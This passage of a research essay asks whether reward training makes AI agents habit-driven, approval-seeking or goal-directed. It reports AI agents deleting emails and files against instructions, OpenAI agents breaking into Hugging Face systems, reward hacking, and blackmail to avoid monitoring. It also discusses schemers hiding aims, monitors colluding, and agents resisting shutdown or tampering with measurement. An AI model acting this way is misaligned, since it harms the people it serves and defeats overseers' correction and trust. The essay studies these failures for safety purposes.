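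They also found that the signal depends on how an outcome was presented to the model. In one test, the environment reported the model's exact gain or loss after the wind, whether or not a message had announced it. The researchers fitted the direction on announced runs and measured how often it ranked a good outcome above a bad one, where 50% is chance. Before RL, it did so 83% of the time in announced runs and 58% in unannounced ones. After RL, the figures were 89% and 65%. A direction that measured only the outcome's value would have done equally well in both kinds of run.

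The maze had tiles to seek and tiles to avoid, but the model couldn't stop the wind, so its reaction to the news couldn't change the outcome. The model might have been acting on a preference, or it might only have registered that one tile was worth more, as we can know the price of gold without wanting any. *Do bots feel bad?* lists both among the interpretations left open by Han and colleagues' original work.

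### Representations of the grader

The maze studies look for representations of the value of an outcome in the task, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, looks for representations of the grader. Anthropic studied an earlier or otherwise different version of the model while it trained on coding tasks. The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. These descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic checked them against activation directions obtained by contrasting prompts, such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a version that adds that the code will be graded.

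Both methods detected signs of what Anthropic calls grader awareness, which the model almost never put into words. Most of the descriptions showed only passive awareness, noting that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was choosing its actions to satisfy the grader. This second kind occurred almost exclusively in environments that Anthropic had classed as at high risk of exploitation, where another model does the grading and can be fooled. In those environments, both kinds increased during training, but passive awareness increased more. This matches what Højmark and colleagues observed in o3, whose behaviour became more sensitive to beliefs about its grader as RL went on.

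Anthropic then steered the model away from these representations while it worked on the high-risk tasks. The model's solutions changed little, but it became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it was following the user's instructions. The reward for behaviour also fell, and it fell most with the direction that most specifically described exploiting a grader.

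So, with the prompt held constant, the grader representation helped to cause some of the rewarded behaviour. But this doesn't show that the model acted in order to gain approval. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food whenever a light is on, switching off the light will stop the pressing, whether the rat wants the food or is acting from habit. A representation of being graded could likewise be a cue for a certain style of writing. To test for a goal, Anthropic would have to leave that representation in place and change what approval is worth to the model.

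Another Anthropic experiment fits the cue explanation. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits declined along with the reward. Grader awareness fell only modestly, so the habits must depend partly on other features of the prompts. Awareness was also low in transcripts of actual use inside the company, as we would expect from either a cue or a goal tied to training.

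### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies removed the same representation from a reward-trained model and an imitation-trained copy with matched behaviour. The SFT result from Han and colleagues comes closest, but the effects they report come mainly from steering, and a model can respond to steering along a direction it hardly uses.

The experiment would take fairly little compute in the maze. Researchers would train a clone to imitate the moves of the RL-trained Qwen3-4B. The clone would have to match that model's move probabilities as well as its score, because RL made the model's moves much more predictable. The researchers would then repeat both measurements on the clone. If the direction accounted for about 38% of the explained variation and removing it weakened the reaction to news by about 19%, learning those moves would be enough to produce the change. If the figures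 stayed near 3% and 2%, the change would have come from learning by reward. The experiment would need several pairs of runs, since the two existing RL runs differ so much.

Testing whether the signal is connected to a goal also requires mazes where the model can escape the wind. Suppose it can do so by going north in one maze and south in another. Editing the network so that the upcoming tile registers as bad should make a goal-directed model go north in the first maze and south in the second. If the same edit pushed the model north in both, the edit would be acting on the move itself rather than on the value of where the move leads.

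## Why the difference matters for risk

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to free up storage space by deleting old files every night. During training, nobody needed a file more than 90 days old, and the grader scored the agent by how much space was free in the morning. This training could produce three different agents with the same record. A routine agent lists files older than 90 days and deletes them. A user-directed agent deletes files because the company no longer needs them. An approval-seeking agent deletes them because it expects the grader to approve.

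The table shows how each might respond to three changes. In the first, a customer sues the company over last year's orders, and the company tells the agent about the lawsuit without mentioning files. In the second, an administrator removes the agent's permission to delete from one drive. In the third, the agent moves to a system where nobody scores its work.

| Agent | The company now needs old records | The system refuses to delete | Nobody is scoring |
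|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Deletes them | Repeats the command, or does whatever followed such errors in training | Carries on as before |
| User-directed | Keeps them | Asks the administrator, or finds another way that the company would accept | Carries on as before |
| Approval-seeking | Deletes them if it thinks the grader still counts only free space | Looks for another way to raise the score, perhaps by tampering with the measurement | Hard to predict |

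The routine agent and the approval-seeking agent may both delete the records, so the lawsuit alone doesn't distinguish them. Changing what they believe about the grader could distinguish them, as it did for the o3 checkpoints.

An approval-seeking agent's behaviour without a grader depends on how it handles uncertainty about whether it is being graded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes two possible agents. The first always acts on the chance that it is still in training, however small that chance looks. The second cares less about approval as it becomes surer that nobody is scoring it, so its remaining motives, good or bad, take over. Training should favour the first, since the second will sometimes try less hard for approval when a grader is present. But this pressure may be weak if nothing in training looks as convincingly real as actual use.

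### Routines that outlast their purpose

The routine agent could destroy evidence the company needs, even if it has read about the lawsuit and understood it. Models that carry on after researchers delete their task are similarly ready to act without checking what the action is for.

In real incidents, it is hard to tell whether an agent acted from habit or because it lacked information. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The workflow had worked properly for weeks on a test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without approval and continued after she told it to stop. The instruction to wait was apparently lost when the agent compressed the mail to fit its working memory.

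That would mean the agent didn't know the rule when it made the first deletions, though it doesn't explain why the order to stop had no effect. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence that it knew the rule at the time, because Yue's question had just restated the rule.

Redwood Research nevertheless suspects that routines, such as hardcoding the answer to a faulty test, are safer than approval-seeking because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances. If the administrator removes the routine agent's permission to delete, the agent has no reason to look for the administrator's password, because it isn't trying to free up space.

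This argument works well for short routines whose effects people can undo, but it is much weaker when an agent acts quickly and irreversibly. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, someone who needed ten seconds to notice and intervene would lose almost 4,700 files, whether the cause was a habit, a misunderstanding or a plan.

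Long routines can also include ways around obstacles. RL on difficult tasks rewards agents for recovering from errors, so an agent could learn to respond to "permission denied" by trying another account. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an earlier training run had reinforced complex cheating, mainly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of tools and systems. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the main model involved more likely to use similar techniques in the tests.

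A routine agent should still do worse than a planner when it meets an obstacle unlike any in its training. But this weakness gives less protection as training covers more obstacles.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome

An agent that does pursue an outcome may have learned to pursue the wrong one. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended.

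Such an agent still hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), which describes a later version of the experiment, a standard agent collected 59.13% of the coins and a baseline agent 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Imitation-trained language models likewise learned to read the instructions for Sokoban once those instructions varied.

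The CoinRun agent may have learned a complicated habit of running right and jumping over things rather than a goal of reaching the right-hand end. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two predictions of its path, one that treats the agent as pursuing some reward and another that treats it as a device with a fixed policy. They made this comparison only for a much simpler grid world. In a devaluation test, which is more demanding, the agent would learn separately that touching the end wall loses points, then play the usual levels without feedback.

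Another of their games has the same ambiguity. Each chest the agent opened earned it a reward and used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent might have come to value keys for their own sake, or it might have had a habit of picking them up.

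The distinction affects what else the agent might do. If the storage agent had free space as an aim of its own, wider permissions would help it, and being switched off would stop it from freeing more. It would therefore have a reason to seek access and avoid shutdown even if it valued neither in itself. Langosco and colleagues raise this concern about advanced systems, though the CoinRun agents showed neither behavior. A routine agent has no such incentive. The user-directed agent might also find wider access useful, but if the company asks it to stop, continuing no longer serves the company.

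### Flawed training environments

This problem is more complicated for developers of language models because their graders often reward the wrong thing from the start. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 repositories of training environments during a single RL run. One public environment had revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had contained the correct solution in its version history.

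Models learn to exploit such flaws. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially more reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had extensive RL, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks, though this comparison covers only two models. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three models through training and found that hacking on a separate coding benchmark rose after SFT on synthetic examples as well as after RL. So imitation can also introduce the behaviour, at least when the examples come from a similar environment.

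The effects can spread well beyond code. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The runs that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then tested the models in unrelated situations. In one, a trading assistant could fabricate evidence against a human colleague to expand its own role. In another, a model could use blackmail to stop people from installing a system that would monitor it.

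Misaligned behaviour increased as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. It also did not increase when models were trained on the same problems with the flaws patched, so RL alone was not the cause. However, when the training prompt described exploiting the tests as acceptable, the models still cheated but scored about the same on the misalignment evaluations as models that had never learned to cheat.

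Training never rewarded these models for framing a colleague, so it must have changed something more general than the rewarded trick. But this is not evidence of approval-seeking, since framing a colleague would not please a code grader. Similar effects can also occur without reward. Jose and Stastny cite work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model misbehave in unrelated contexts.

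They also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of hacking and defended it when challenged. After RL, however, it was more misaligned than the models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. What a model says about its values may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

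The Hugging Face incident looks more like approval-seeking. OpenAI reports that most of the agents had already obtained their test's answer by cheating. They had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found its answer, so many continued attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own grader had no such check, and the extra work gained them nothing. A simple routine for obtaining answers would presumably have stopped once it had produced one.

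Persistence probably also played a part. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it appeared impossible. This could reflect a trained tendency to keep trying, a strong interest in the score, or both. The published excerpts of their reasoning aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

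### Reward-seekers and schemers

In discussions of AI risk, a schemer is a model that behaves well during training to protect a hidden long-term aim. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that models that seek reward or similar signals of success are less dangerous than schemers, for three reasons.

Reward-seekers are usually easy to satisfy, because a developer can grant a high score with almost no effort or resources. Their selfishness also helps when one copy of the model monitors another, because a monitor that cares only about its own score gains nothing by hiding the other's misconduct. They also tend to reveal themselves. A developer could honestly offer a model control over its own reward inside a sealed system. A reward-seeker should accept even if this leads the developer to withdraw it from use, whereas a schemer would decline and wait.

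The same essay gives reasons these advantages may not last. A reward-seeker does good work only where someone might check it, so it could fill a safety research programme with convincing but wrong work while progress in AI capabilities, which is easier to measure, continues. Because it takes little to satisfy a reward-seeker, an outsider or another AI could easily bribe it. One copy might adopt a longer-term aim during use and spread it to other copies through shared notes. A powerful enough reward-seeker might also decide that controlling its developers was the most reliable way to secure its score.

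The risk also depends on the length of the task. If a model's reward depends on an hour of work, seizing control of anything large is unlikely to increase that reward in time. This protection mostly disappears if the model treats months of deployment as one task.

Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, and the Hugging Face incident gives it mixed support. The agents' misbehaviour was visible, but that didn't prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks earlier. The agents were also less selfish than the analysis would suggest. They had separate tasks but shared discoveries, divided up the work, and sometimes sought access or credentials that helped the group instead of their own tasks. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.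 Real models may therefore combine reward-seeking with other tendencies that undo the features that make reward-seeking safer.

It is reasonable to prefer a reward-seeker to a schemer of equal ability, but a developer who responds carelessly to a reward-seeker may end up with something close to a schemer. Training against every visible sign of reward-seeking may select for a model that values staying in use above its current score. Such a model would refuse the honest offer of reward to avoid exposing itself, and would be about as hard to detect as a schemer.

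### Why a devaluation score is not a danger score

A model's score on the devaluation test depends on which outcome the experimenter devalues, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. The next table adds a fourth storage agent, which has free space as an aim of its own, and shows whether each agent would stop deleting files.

| Agent | The company no longer wants files deleted | The grader no longer rewards free space | Deleting no longer frees space |
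|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | No | No | No |
| User-directed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval-seeking | No | Yes | Yes, if the grader measures free space |
| Own aim of free space | No | No | Yes |

The agent with its own aim is clearly goal-directed and passes the contingency test in the last column. It is also the hardest of the four to correct, because it understands what its actions achieve and doesn't care what the company wants. The user-directed agent passes the same test but is the easiest to correct.

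Correcting an agent depends on its sensitivity to what the user wants now. An agent fixed on the company's original wish for more space might treat the new wish as an obstacle. The routine agent isn't sensitive to the company's wishes at all, but it doesn't resist being switched off unless resisting has become part of the routine. A high score is therefore good news if it comes from the first column, but may be bad news if it comes only from the other two.

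### Rewarding better behaviour

Which of these sensitivities RL strengthens may depend on what it rewards. In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with realistic conversations. The grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

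In another version, all the new conversations were about health. The model still scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.136.

The most informative control used the same multi-domain conversations and the same amount of training, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. The gains therefore depended on what was rewarded.

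These evaluations score behaviour, so they can't show whether the model acts for the user's sake. It might have acquired better habits, or become better at recognising what evaluators like. The study also didn't compare the model with a copy trained by imitation, which might have improved as much after supervised fine-tuning on the best answers.

The new training made models harder to push into bad behaviour. A prompt encouraging bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on five health evaluations by 0.251, but lowered the new model's by only 0.119. A prompt encouraging careful advice helped both models about equally, so the new model had not simply become less responsive to prompts. It also resisted later fine-tuning on bad medical advice better than a model from before RL, though Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary RL might have had the same effect.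 This resistance is useful when the model already behaves well, but it could make it harder for developers to correct mistakes later.

Training a model to behave well can also fail to hold up when later training rewards cheating. Khursheed and colleagues used coding environments with exploitable tests to train gpt-oss-20b and the versions that had learned written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. On tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, this training raised the original model's rate of cheating from 3% to 38%. The models with the rules learned to cheat as well, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. The earlier training still had some effect, since these models cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike the coding environments.

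### What developers could do with the results

Different results would call for different responses, even when the harmful action is the same.

| Test result | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps deleting and can't say what the company now needs | Ignorance | Store lasting instructions where the agent can't lose them, and check that it can recall them |
| Keeps deleting although it knows the company needs the files, whatever it believes about the grader | Habit, or a failure to use what it knows | Vary users' goals in training, and require approval for irreversible actions |
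| Changes only when its beliefs about the grader change | Approval-seeking | Improve the grader, keep some checks out of training, and inspect work that nobody scores |
| Ignores the company and the grader but changes methods when deletion stops freeing space | An aim of its own | Withdraw its access and investigate earlier checkpoints |
| Adapts to the company's needs even when the grader rewards something else | User-directed action | Widen its permissions gradually, and repeat the test after further training |

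Some measures make sense whatever the result. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Developers can also isolate and monitor an agent without knowing why it misbehaves.

The effects of other measures also depend on the type of agent. OpenAI plans to expand its use of graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken and either asking for clarification or stopping. An approval-seeking agent would have a reason to stop whenever it thought such a grader was present, while a routine agent might learn to stop only at the kinds of broken task it had seen. Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to adjust quickly to a better grader, perhaps after little training or after just being given a description of the new rewards that they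 trust. A rapid change in behaviour therefore wouldn't show that a model had started to care about the user.

Developers would also have to keep the devaluation test out of training. A model rewarded for passing it could learn to stop whenever a message resembled the test, and would then pass without considering what the user wanted. To detect this, developers would need new versions of the test with unfamiliar tasks and different ways of changing an outcome's value.
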